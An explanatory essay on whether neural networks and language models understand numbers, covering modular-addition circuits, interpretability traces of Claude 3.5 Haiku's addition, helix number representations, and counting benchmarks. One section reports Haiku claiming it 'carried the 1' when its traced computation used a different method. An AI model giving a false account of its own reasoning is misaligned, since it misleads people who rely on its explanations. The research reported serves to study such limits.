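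Other researchers have looked for what all these networks have in common. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, think each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that fits every group. Similarly, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In a simpler network that adds modulo 23, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that each neuron gives an unreliable indication of the answer based on one circle, and that the errors cancel out over hundreds of neurons. Which circle a neuron ends up with depends on its random starting weights. It is less clear why training should lead to circles at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026)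 argues that earlier work hadn't fully explained this, because showing that circles can perform the addition doesn't show that training must find them.

### Telling three from six

In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, 0 and 1 were 17 steps apart on a circle. This spacing doesn't affect the sums. For example, modulo 7, if each number is two steps from the next, the order around the circle becomes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and addition still works even though 3 is where 6 would be in the usual order.

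McCracken and colleagues make use of this. They multiply all the numbers by a constant to turn one circle into another, so that they can compare neurons. They don't use it to ask what the signs mean, but it leads to an argument about that too. Multiplying every number by 2 modulo 7 gives

| Old label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

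The true sum 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2, which is also true. This works for every sum, because if a + b and c differ by a multiple of 7, so do 2a + 2b and 2c. No two numbers get the same new label, so the relabeling only changes the order of the complete list of 49 sums.

Suppose someone sees this list in unfamiliar signs and knows it shows addition modulo 7. She can find the sign for 0, since 0 is the only number that gives itself when added to itself. But she can't tell which of the other six signs means 3, because multiplying every number by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 modulo 7 keeps all the sums correct. This argument is stronger than the one about the relabelled adder, because here even the operation stays the same.

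The network that adds modulo 113 is in her position, with 112 candidates for 3. Its researchers know which input they call 3, but the sums it learned from don't single that number out. As with the calculator, multiplication would help, since doubling every number modulo 7 turns the true equation 3 × 5 = 1 into the false one 6 × 3 = 2. Even then, clock numbers wouldn't be much use for counting apples, because modulo 7 a bowl of seven would count the same as an empty one.

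Ordinary whole numbers don't allow such a relabelling. Suppose that we give each of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on a new label from the same list, using every label once, and that all the sums stay true. Call the new label of 1 k. Then 2 must become 2k, because it is 1 + 1, and 3 must become 3k. Every label we use is therefore a multiple of k. But we have to use the label 1 somewhere, and it is a multiple of k only if k is 1, so no label has changed. Doubling, which worked for a calculator that only adds, is no exception, because it leaves nothing to stand for the odd numbers. (If we include negative numbers, there is one relabelling that works, which is to reverse every sign.)

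Ordinary sums thus determine three's place among the whole numbers. On Benacerraf's view, that place is most of what there is to determine about three, but he also required a connection between numbers and collections of things, which no list of sums supplies. A network could get every sum right and still have no way to tell whether a bowl holds three apples.

Networks can calculate with signs that have no fixed meaning. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on sequences of up to 200 calculations, including clock addition. They gave the 16 signs new meanings at random in every sequence, so the network could work out a sign's meaning only from the calculations around it. With enough calculations in the sequence, it got nearly all the answers right, even for kinds of calculation that weren't in its training. Todd and colleagues found no circles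 in the network. It relied on rules that people use in puzzles, such as that a sign that leaves another unchanged must be zero, or that an answer already taken can't be right again. It did much worse, at about 60%, when it had to chain several calculations together. Working out signs from the calculations around them is close to working with numbers as Benacerraf described them. But when the calculations are all clock addition, the network still can't work out which sign is three.

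### Withholding zero

A network that finds the rule behind its examples might also find a number that is missing from them. Zeng and colleagues tested this with zero in ordinary arithmetic. They made 10,000 training problems with two to four one-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They left out every problem that had a 0 before the equals sign or an answer of exactly 0, and tested the network on such problems, for instance 3 − 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. The digit 0 still appeared in training at the end of answers like 10. Zeng and colleagues point out that the Babylonians also had a sign to mark an empty place but no number zero.

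The researchers trained a small network and three larger ones the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Of the larger three, one started from scratch, one had first learned to predict ordinary web text, and one had first learned to predict web text without arithmetic. To prepare the text without arithmetic, they turned most numerals into words and threw out documents that still contained signs such as + or =, which left 45% of the collection. They wanted to test whether language helps a learner reach new mathematical concepts, as Carey thinks it does for children.

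None of the networks discovered zero. They learned to solve problems like those in their training, but their performance on problems with zero did not improve over 50,000 training steps. Two models, each with a billion weights, did no better. Zeng and colleagues gave these two models new symbols for the digits so that they couldn't rely on arithmetic they had already seen.

This changed when a few of the training problems contained zero. With 64 such problems out of 10,000, the network trained on the filtered text got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples than the network trained without any text. So language helped, though nobody knows yet what the network got from it. The filtered text still contained number words, presumably including "zero" and "nothing".

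The researchers then withheld each of the other digits in turn. The networks did best with digits in the middle, such as 4 and 5, and worst with 0 and 9. When the arithmetic used only the digits 0 to 7, 0 and 7 were the hardest. Zero is therefore less of a special case than Zeng and colleagues suggest in their introduction. The researchers think the networks can fill a gap between digits they have seen but can't go beyond the lowest or highest of them, which would explain why both ends are hard.

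Their list of mistakes covers one training run for each digit. When the right answer was 3 and the network got it wrong, it wrote 4 in 76% of cases. When 3 was part of the problem, 70% of its mistakes were consistent with reading the 3 as a 4. So the network had placed 3 near its correct value, but not exactly there. It was further off with 0, where three quarters of its mistakes on problems containing that digit were consistent with reading it as 4 or 5.

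The failure with zero counts less against the networks than it seems to. A problem like 5 − 5 + 3 = 3 contains no zero, so the training could include it, and a network could learn from such problems that 5 − 5 doesn't change the total. But the network had to guess that people write the result of 5 − 5 with the same symbol that ends 10 and 20, which is partly a convention. A person might guess this because the answers from 10 to 19 end in 0 to 9 in order. But Alex had learned where 7 and 8 come in the order before anyone tested him on quantities, and nobody had taught the networks where 0 comes.

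More worryingly, the networks did worst at both ends, where the idea of a successor, or of counting backwards, would help most. On this evidence, they hadn't learned either idea. However, they were much smaller than present language models, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether letting them work through a problem in steps would help.

### What learning adds to calculating

Beckmann and Queloz see grokking as a first sign that a network can do more than imitate. They think understanding means seeing connections, and they call it principled when a model stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact mechanism that connects them. The network that adds modulo 113 fits this description well. It replaced about 3,800 separate sums with one method that also solved nearly 9,000 others.

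The clerk's card is at least as compact, so by this standard it isn't obvious why the network should understand more than a calculator. The network did find its method itself, but as with the pairing AI, this is mainly evidence that the method is general. The calculator is better at addition, because its rule also works for longer numbers, while the network has no input for 114.

Learning does make a difference to Searle's claim that any meaning in a computer comes from its programmers and users. The people who built this network didn't program the circles into it and had to analyze it to find them. So its inner workings don't match addition because a programmer understood the method. Searle could reply that people still chose the sums and decided which answers were right, and that the clerk could do all the network's multiplications by hand without knowing what they were for. Both points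 are true, and the relabelling argument partly supports him, since only the researchers' labels make one of the network's inputs 3 instead of 6.

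## A language model adding 36 and 59

The networks that learned clock arithmetic were trained only on sums. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it learns to add because some of that text contains sums. It processes text as tokens, chunks often several letters long, and produces one token at a time. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that such models learn their own strategies during training, and that their developers don't understand how the models do most of what they do.

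In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model correctly answered 95.

### Two routes to 95

Haiku estimated the size of the total and computed its last digit at the same time. One route added something near 36 to something near 60 and got about 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Later steps combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

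Children learn to write down the 5 of 15, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. The clerk's card also carries a mark from each column to the next. Nothing in Haiku's trace corresponds to a carried 1. The 9 in 95 comes from the estimate, which already includes whatever the last digits add to the total. This works only if the estimate is close enough. With an estimate of 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85.

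The step from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5" is a memorized table, much like the one most people know by heart. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain why a network of this kind needs one. A neuron adds up what it receives from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose that a single neuron could detect directly that two digits make 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Let p(1) be what it receives when the first digit is 1, let q(4) be what it receives when the second digit is 4, and so on, with the threshold at zero. Then

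p(1) + q(4) > 0 and p(2) + q(3) > 0

Adding these and regrouping gives

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the neuron is also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore has to recognize particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, before it can group all the pairs whose sums end in the same digit.

### How the trace was made

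The neurons of a large language model are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to stand in for Haiku's neurons. Its 30 million units, called features, usually have clearer roles than neurons do, and only about 235 of them are active on average at each token. To find out what a feature does when the model adds, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted which ones activated it. A feature for totals near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 appears as a grid of dots.

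For a single sum, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The graph of these contributions can have millions of connections. They removed the weak ones and grouped similar features by hand. Removing weak connections typically leaves a tenth of the features, which still account for about four fifths of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

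All this describes the stand-in, so they tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They reversed the activity of one group of features at a time and looked at what changed:

| Features reversed | What happened |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The last-digit route failed, the estimate mostly survived, and the answer was 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | The same, but the answer was 91 |
| The pair "6 and 9" | The answer spread over a range of about five numbers |
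| The rough sizes of the two numbers | The estimate failed and the last-digit route survived |

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. If Haiku had reached 98 by adding 9 to itself once the 6 was gone, removing the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. More importantly, they could damage either route and leave the other largely intact.

This is also some evidence that Haiku doesn't carry, since a carried 1 would make the tens depend on the last digits. The answers 98 and 91 don't show whether it carries, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 5 also carry a 1. The survival of the estimate isn't conclusive either, because Lindsey and colleagues caution that some effects on features follow automatically from how they intervene. A better test would replace "6 and 9" with "1 and 3", which makes 4 with nothing to carry. A model that carries should then answer 84, and one that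 looks for a number near 92 ending in 4 should answer 94.

The trace leaves out a lot. The stand-in fails to reproduce about a fifth of the activity it was trained to copy (a reconstruction error of 21.7%). The trace can show that information about 36 reached the equals sign, but not why Haiku moved it there. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues useful insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The steps in the trace may also be wrong. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows, in a toy network whose workings are known, that a stand-in of this type can turn a long chain of steps into several short chains that produce the same behaviour. Its evidence from real language models is preliminary, but Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar case, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark kept activating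 each other and their graph showed only one step. So the number and order of the steps that led to 95 are uncertain. The case for two routes is stronger, because reversing features changed Haiku's own answers.

### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. Its explanation was the method taught in school, adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to make 9. But when they traced how Haiku had produced this answer, they found the same features as before, so as far as anyone can tell, it had used a different method.

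They take this as a case of a model having an ability without insight into it, and they attribute it to Haiku having learned to add in a different way from how it learned to explain addition. Its training text contains people's explanations of how they add, and it learned to produce similar ones. The two routes to 95 developed through countless small changes to its weights, and no text describes them. The reply can therefore be read as both a failure of self-knowledge and a learned account of how people add, because Haiku had only the learned account to offer in place of knowledge about itself.

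As a justification, though, Haiku's reply is faultless, and a teacher who asks "How did you get that?" usually wants a justification. Saying that the total seemed to be about 92 and had to end in 5 would give a weaker reason for believing that it is 95. But Haiku presented its justification as an account of what it had done. The justifications given by Cassie, the counting agent, were valuable because they changed with the case. If Haiku would have given the same reply however it had added, the reply is evidence that it knows a correct method of addition, but not that it used that method.

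People aren't reliable at explaining their own arithmetic either. Most adults, if asked how they know that 6 + 9 is 15, can only say that they know it. Someone might work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1, but still recite the school method when a child asks how to do it. We wouldn't conclude that this person doesn't understand the numbers. A person can understand three while knowing little about how their own mind handles it.

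But a person can redo the sum with a pencil and then report that she carried the 1 because she saw herself do it. Haiku had answered in one word, so it had no written steps to look back on. A model that writes out its working can describe what it wrote, but those steps may not show how it reached the answer. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude settled on the number that a calculation should end with and then found steps that led to it. Those steps were also a justification, though Claude wrote them before giving the answer. One false account of one sum can't show that language models never report their own states correctly, and researchers have since run experiments to test whether they can.

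### Rules of thumb and spirals

Other models do something similar to Haiku's combination of a rough size and a last digit. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already described this in four openly available models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. For 226 − 68, one neuron was active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others responded to other simple patterns in the numbers. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of the answers that fitted its pattern, and 158 scored highest because so many neurons raised its score.

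About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for the model to get the arithmetic right. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of thumb they could describe, though they counted any overlap of at least 60% as a match. They concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by following a proper algorithm or remembering all the answers.

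In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a newer Llama. They concluded that the models do follow an algorithm, the addition of angles that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and the Llama got 98.0%.

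Each of these numbers is a single token, so to begin with nothing tells the model that 13 contains a 3. In training it gives every number a position along a line and on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. A line and a circle together make a spiral, or helix. The position of a number a consists of nine coordinates: a itself and, for each circle of T steps,

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

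This table gives the angles for three of the numbers:

| Number | On the line | Circle of 2 | Circle of 5 | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 180° | 216° | 108° | 10.8° |
| 8 | 8 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 28.8° |
| 13 | 13 | 180° | 216° | 108° | 46.8° |

3 and 13 have the same positions on the circles of 2, 5 and 10, because those positions depend only on the last digit, but they have different positions on the line and the largest circle. The representation again combines a precise last digit with an approximate size.

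To check whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the state for a different number. When they used the real state from another run, the model's score for the answer to the sum with the new number rose by 8.34 on average. The score rose by 7.21 with a state calculated from the helix, by 6.83 with one calculated from the circles without the line, and by only 3.09 with one calculated from a smooth curve without circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

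The helix's nine coordinates carry most of what GPT-J needs for adding, but they don't capture everything about how it represents numbers. A general-purpose summary with nine coordinates did better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5, and even finding x when x − a = 0. GPT-J's representation of numbers also breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that the step from 99 to 100 differs from the earlier ones. This matters because part of understanding three is seeing that the rule that leads from 2 to 3 continues in the same way.

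The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 is a rule of thumb on its own, but many such neurons together could read a position off a line or a circle. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that fit both descriptions, and others that circles can't describe, such as one for totals that start with 9. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. The clerk's two instructions always give the right sum, for numerals of any length. GPT-J's method gets one in five sums below 200 wrong, so it is at best an approximation to adding angles.

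This doesn't mean the model understands the numbers less than the clerk does. Her card never uses the size of a number, so if she wrote 915 by mistake, she couldn't tell from the card that two numbers below 100 can't add up to that much. People who understand numbers routinely use rough size and patterns like odd and even, if only to catch mistakes.

### The same sum in other places

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 was also active in texts not written as sums, whereas a calculator adds only when someone presses the plus key. One such text was a table of astronomical observations. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had begun at minute 6, so the next number, the minute it ended, was likely to be 45. Another was a table of costs that rose by about $9,000 a month, from $26,880 to $35,820.

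In one example, Haiku had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and its last two digits come from the same sum as before. Haiku used five features that it also uses for plain arithmetic, along with others that represent when the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 and 9" with the one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

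Haiku can also compute a sum without giving it as the answer. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but cues that the calculation is unfinished also trigger further steps that use the 9 to get 27.

William Rapaport complained that the calculator Cal couldn't set itself problems. Haiku did something like this with the *Polymer* reference, which doesn't indicate that anything needs adding and doesn't include the founding year. How Haiku recognized that addition would help is unknown. But the rule it applied so widely was about last digits. The corresponding feature for three would respond to 3, 13 and 23 alike, and in all these texts the numbers were already written as numerals. Haiku's use of addition is general across minutes, dollars and years, but it lacks the generality of Yudkowsky's pairing AI, which could apply "three" to anything it could pick out as separate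 items.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a case of addition that doesn't start from two numerals. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models with a helix, questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 + 8 = 14 in the ordinary way, and then converts 14 to February. Although it arranges the months in a circle, it doesn't add on that circle by clock arithmetic, the method the small networks used. It handles weekdays and hours similarly. For steps of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

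The evidence comes from experiments in which Feucht and colleagues moved the model's internal state from one question to another. When they put the state for the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. They also did the reverse, putting the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. In over 60% of such cases, the model gave the number they expected, here 14, or that number plus 100. They can only partly explain the extra 100. The model never answered with a month. Even when it had got a month question wrong, as it might with 20 months after October, the moved state often produced the right total, 30, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

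All these tasks use the same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer. When the researchers removed them, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead removed all the layer's other neurons, accuracy was still 86%. The 28 neurons divide into groups, each of which works out the sum on one circle. Two of the neurons deal only with odd and even, and removing them shifted the model's answers to neighbouring numbers.

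To find the month four months after March, Llama computes an internal total of 3 + 4 = 7, which gives July. When the researchers changed such totals, the answer generally changed to match, so replacing 7 with 6 would give June, though they had to exaggerate the change tenfold. Llama can therefore use "March" as it would the numeral 3 in a sum. A person who knows that March is the third month uses three in its ordinal sense, and the model connects that use with arithmetic through parts it relies on to answer. This evidence covers only one model and one kind of question. Feucht and colleagues didn't test counting backwards or how many months lie between two dates, and they don't know how 14 becomes February. They also found that although Llama can add six months to August, it can't do the general operation, modular arithmetic, when asked for it outright, for example modulo 12.

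### One "three" or several

If "three" in "three apples" and "three" in "the number after two" had nothing in common inside a model, it would be odd to say that the model had a concept of three. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared such uses of numbers in four models, the older BERT and GPT-2 and the newer Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math. They wrote sentences using the numbers 1 to 9 as a quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), as a successor, as the larger or smaller of two numbers, in sums and products, and as examples of odd or prime numbers. For each sentence, they recorded the model's internal state at the number.

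They found no single "three" in Qwen2.5-Math. The states for different uses mostly varied in different directions, with an overlap typically below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest overlap, about 0.4, was between the number after and the number before. Even the digit "3" and the word "three" were represented separately. The uses do share an arrangement of the numbers. For nearly all of them, 3 lies nearer to 4 than to 9, and rotating and stretching the pattern for one use largely turns it into the pattern for another. After this conversion, the patterns correlated at 0.80 to 0.90. Odd and prime numbers fitted less well.

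Benacerraf would not have objected to several threes. In his view, something is three because of its place among the other numbers, and here each use has its own set of nine items, arranged in much the same way. Hu and colleagues go further and suggest that understanding arises when a system adapts such a shared arrangement to different tasks.

The evidence supports less than that. The kind of correlation Hu and colleagues used can easily come out high with only nine numbers. A simpler comparison of shapes is more convincing, because the mismatch between uses was about 0.01, against at least 0.077 when they shuffled the numbers. Some of the separation may also reflect the different wording of the sentences. Most importantly, they changed nothing inside the models, so their results don't show whether a model uses the similarity between three apples and the number after two. Feucht and colleagues'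 transplants show that kind of connection for months and sums. Nobody has shown it for "three apples", and in any case Hu and colleagues tested the models only on words about apples.

### Does stronger mathematics answer Searle?

The sums in these experiments are easy. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that language models are surprisingly good at mathematical reasoning, but that researchers have only a limited understanding of how the models do even simple tasks. Suppose such a model could prove new theorems about numbers.

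A follower of Searle could accept that, because his argument doesn't depend on the machine being bad at its task. If getting 7 from 3 and 4 gave the clerk no understanding, a longer calculation that ends in a proof wouldn't either. The trace of 36 + 59 even seems to support Searle's view that people consciously follow the rules of long division, while machines only seem to follow them. Haiku's explanation gave a rule that the model apparently hadn't followed, in the words people use when they have followed one.

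The best answer to Searle relies more on the internal evidence than on any theorems. He held that whatever meaning a computer's symbols have comes from its programmers and users. No programmer put the sum 1959 + 36 into Haiku, and a reader who sees "1995" in a list of references has no reason to think of addition. Yet the sum explains why Haiku wrote 1995, and when the researchers replaced one part of it, Haiku wrote 1998. They chose the names of the features but not the effect of swapping them, so something in the machine was doing arithmetic on a year before anyone interpreted it that way.

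Searle can accept that and still deny that the arithmetic is about anything to Haiku. But the stronger claim in his later work, that a machine has no computation in it until an observer assigns one, becomes hard to maintain. That claim was already doubtful for the adder, and it is more doubtful for a machine whose arithmetic surprised the people who built it.

The reply that the whole room understands was weak for sums, but better mathematics may strengthen it. A defender could cite far more if the system answered objections to its own proof. However, Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 is a warning against also citing what the system says about its own thinking, because Haiku took that description from people rather than from its own computation.

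Those who equate understanding with use would have a more direct reason to be impressed by a system that proves theorems, because proofs require general reasoning about numbers, which no table of sums or set of rules about last digits could supply. On their view, such a system must understand a great deal about three, such as that it is prime and what follows from that. But they also require that it can apply three to collections, and proofs are poor evidence of that ability, since present models can still miscount items in their input.

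## Present models counting letters, list items and pictured objects

In the best-known of these miscounts, from 2024, leading language models gave the number of r's in "strawberry" as two instead of three, although they could write working computer programs.

Tokens explain much of this mistake. A model receives the word as one or a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. Each token is an arbitrary code that shows nothing of its spelling, so to find the r's, the model must have learned the spelling from other text. It is like someone who has often heard a word but never seen it written. If she thinks the spelling is "strawbery", she will count two r's, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't understand three.

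Spelling may not be the only problem. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) reports that researchers who looked inside models as they counted letters found that early layers encode the number and the last layers suppress it. Asking how many r's are in "strawberry" has also become a poor test, because the question is so famous that the answer may be in a newer model's training text, and the model can then give 3 without counting. Researchers get better evidence from letters, words and pictures that nobody has counted before.

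### Lists of words

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven chat models lists of three to 15 items in brackets and asked for the number of items, as a single integer. Every model got the same 1,300 questions. The models are openly available but no longer new. This table shows how often they were right about lists of common words and of random strings of letters and digits:

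| Model | Common words | Random strings | Typical mistake with common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | no strong pattern |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | a nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | a nearby even number |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | a nearby even number |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | a nearby even number |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | one of a few mid-sized numbers |

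All seven models did better on the random strings than on the words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. If tokens caused these mistakes, the strings should have been harder. The strings were also more distinctive, which may have helped.

Qwen 2.5 32B gave the correct total for every list of ten common words but for only 5% of the lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. This looks like a failure to grasp that adding one item raises the total to the next number, a rule that many children who can count out toys have not grasped either.

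But the mistakes nearly vanished when Ait Hou and colleagues told three of the models, Qwen 32B, Gemma and OLMo, to enumerate the items before giving the total. They were then right at least 97% of the time on lists of 10 to 15 words. So these models can count items and report the total. When they have to answer at once, they do something else, which fails in different ways depending on the model.

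Models that answer wrongly may still have the right number internally. Researchers can test this with a probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity to read off some quantity. When the models answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true number of items 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the count usually exists inside the model and that a late step makes the answer wrong.

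A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Common words are mostly one token each, so a probe might also be reading the length of the text, much as infants in the early experiments might have been responding to the length of the outlines. In other models, Dai and Fan mixed the items to be counted with distractors and could read the count and the total length independently. More troubling, a probe fitted on lists of up to ten words gave about ten for every longer list, so whatever it was reading did not change from 10 to 11 words the way it did from 9 to 10.

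Models may make the same mistake for different reasons. Qwen and Gemma are both biased toward even numbers, so Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct both by reversing and halving the output of a single late component. This corrected 20% to 25% of the mistakes on lists of odd length in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma. Even in Qwen 32B, it fixed 84 answers but broke 182. The Qwen models already had the bias before their developers trained them to chat, and that training made it stronger.

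Ait Hou and colleagues also tested what Qwen 32B treats as one item by giving it lists whose items had more than one word each. When the number of items was even, 65% to 78% of the answers matched the number of items, and at most 12.5% matched the number of pieces separated by spaces. The model usually divided the list as the question intended.

### Rows of identical letters

Numbering the items works for a list of words because the words differ. A model that has written "2. banana" can find its place in the list and go on to the next word. Dai and Fan removed this cue by giving models rows like "a, a, a, a" and asking how many a's there were. They started with one a and added another each time, and didn't let the models use tools. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time.

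They tested 205 models. The median capacity was 50, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a capacity of 352, Claude Fable 5 had 317, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 96. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had a capacity of 2, so it could not count as far as three. Newer models aren't reliably better at this. Claude Opus 4.6 could count more than 600 a's, but its successor, Opus 4.7, could count fewer than 160.

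Many models can either answer at once or first write out their reasoning. Dai and Fan compared the two for 77 models, including these:

| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 131 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| MiniMax M3 | 51 | 56 |

Results for the same model can differ by 20% to 30% between tests, so none of these six clearly improved or worsened. The median change across all 77 was zero, although the models typically produced 224 times as much text when they reasoned.

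Dai and Fan argue that a written note is useful only if the model can tell where in the row it belongs. After writing "40 so far", a model has to continue with the 41st a, which looks just like the 40th and the 42nd. In support, they found that three models could carry out other long tasks, in which each intermediate result had a name, well beyond their counting capacity. Two models also failed when they only had to copy the row, though not until it was a few hundred items long. A person has the same difficulty with a long printed row of a's and can solve it by crossing them off with a pencil.

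A model is right nearly every time up to its limit, and then accuracy typically falls from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the limit. Past that point, many wrong answers are round numbers, and others are off by a fixed amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 too low, answering 197 for 297. When Dai and Fan asked it only for the last digit, it was right 233 times out of 240, in rows of up to 479. Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the last digit of a sum separately from the sum's rough size, and Gemini may do something similar when it counts. But Gemini reasons in writing before it answers, so it could instead have dropped a hundred while reasoning.

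The limit also depends on the symbols. Claude Sonnet 5 could count up to 89 a's separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). This differs from human counting, because a person who knows that anything can be counted would find the section signs no harder. But three was always within the limit, since the lowest limit in Dai and Fan's 242 tests with different letters and separators was five.

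They then looked inside six openly available models. When the row was within the model's limit, a probe could read the exact number of a's from the early layers 69% to 96% of the time. Beyond that limit, the signal in the early layers still grew with the number of a's, but more weakly, and no probe could read the exact number anywhere in the model.

Their best evidence that a model keeps a running total comes from replacing the internal states at the end of one row with those for the last eight to twelve items of another, then letting the row continue. If the inserted states came from a row of 30 a's and five more followed, a model that keeps a running total should answer 35, whatever the length of the row that received them. The model gave exactly the expected answer in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. A table of lengths and their names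 couldn't produce these answers, because the model continued counting from a number that didn't match the text.

### Pictures up to 2024

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so researchers can give it a counting task closer to those given to children. In *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024) showed four such models pictures of one to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art objects. The older two, ViLT and BLIP-2, gave the right number 28.0% and 29.6% of the time, and sometimes failed with one or two objects. GPT-4V was right 73.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 70.6%.

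Testolin and colleagues tested models by the standards that psychologists use for children. ViLT and BLIP-2 were one-knowers at best by these standards, while GPT-4V and Gemini were six-knowers. No child is ever a six-knower, because children go from understanding "four" straight to understanding every number they can count to. A model can therefore score between a four-year-old and a five-year-old without being at any stage children go through.

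They also asked image generators to draw a stated number of things, which is almost the give-a-number task. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was right 33.3% of the time and was classed as a two-knower, DALL-E 2 (38.7%) as a three-knower, and DALL-E 3 (47.7%) as a four-knower. The models are less capable than these labels imply. A child who is a three-knower can hand over three of anything, but DALL-E 2 made no mistakes only when asked for one, two or three apples, three people, or one butterfly. When asked for dots, it sometimes drew the wrong number of them in the shape of the numeral. For eight dots, it drew a large 8 made of dots, so it had connected the word with the numeral and not with the quantity.

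### Dots and photographs in 2026

Two years later, the best models are far ahead of this. Jia and colleagues tested nine on pictures of black dots and on photographs. The second column of this table gives the largest number of dots up to which a model was right at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Dots | Photos of 2–10 objects | Photos of 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% |
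| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 66% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59% | 14% |
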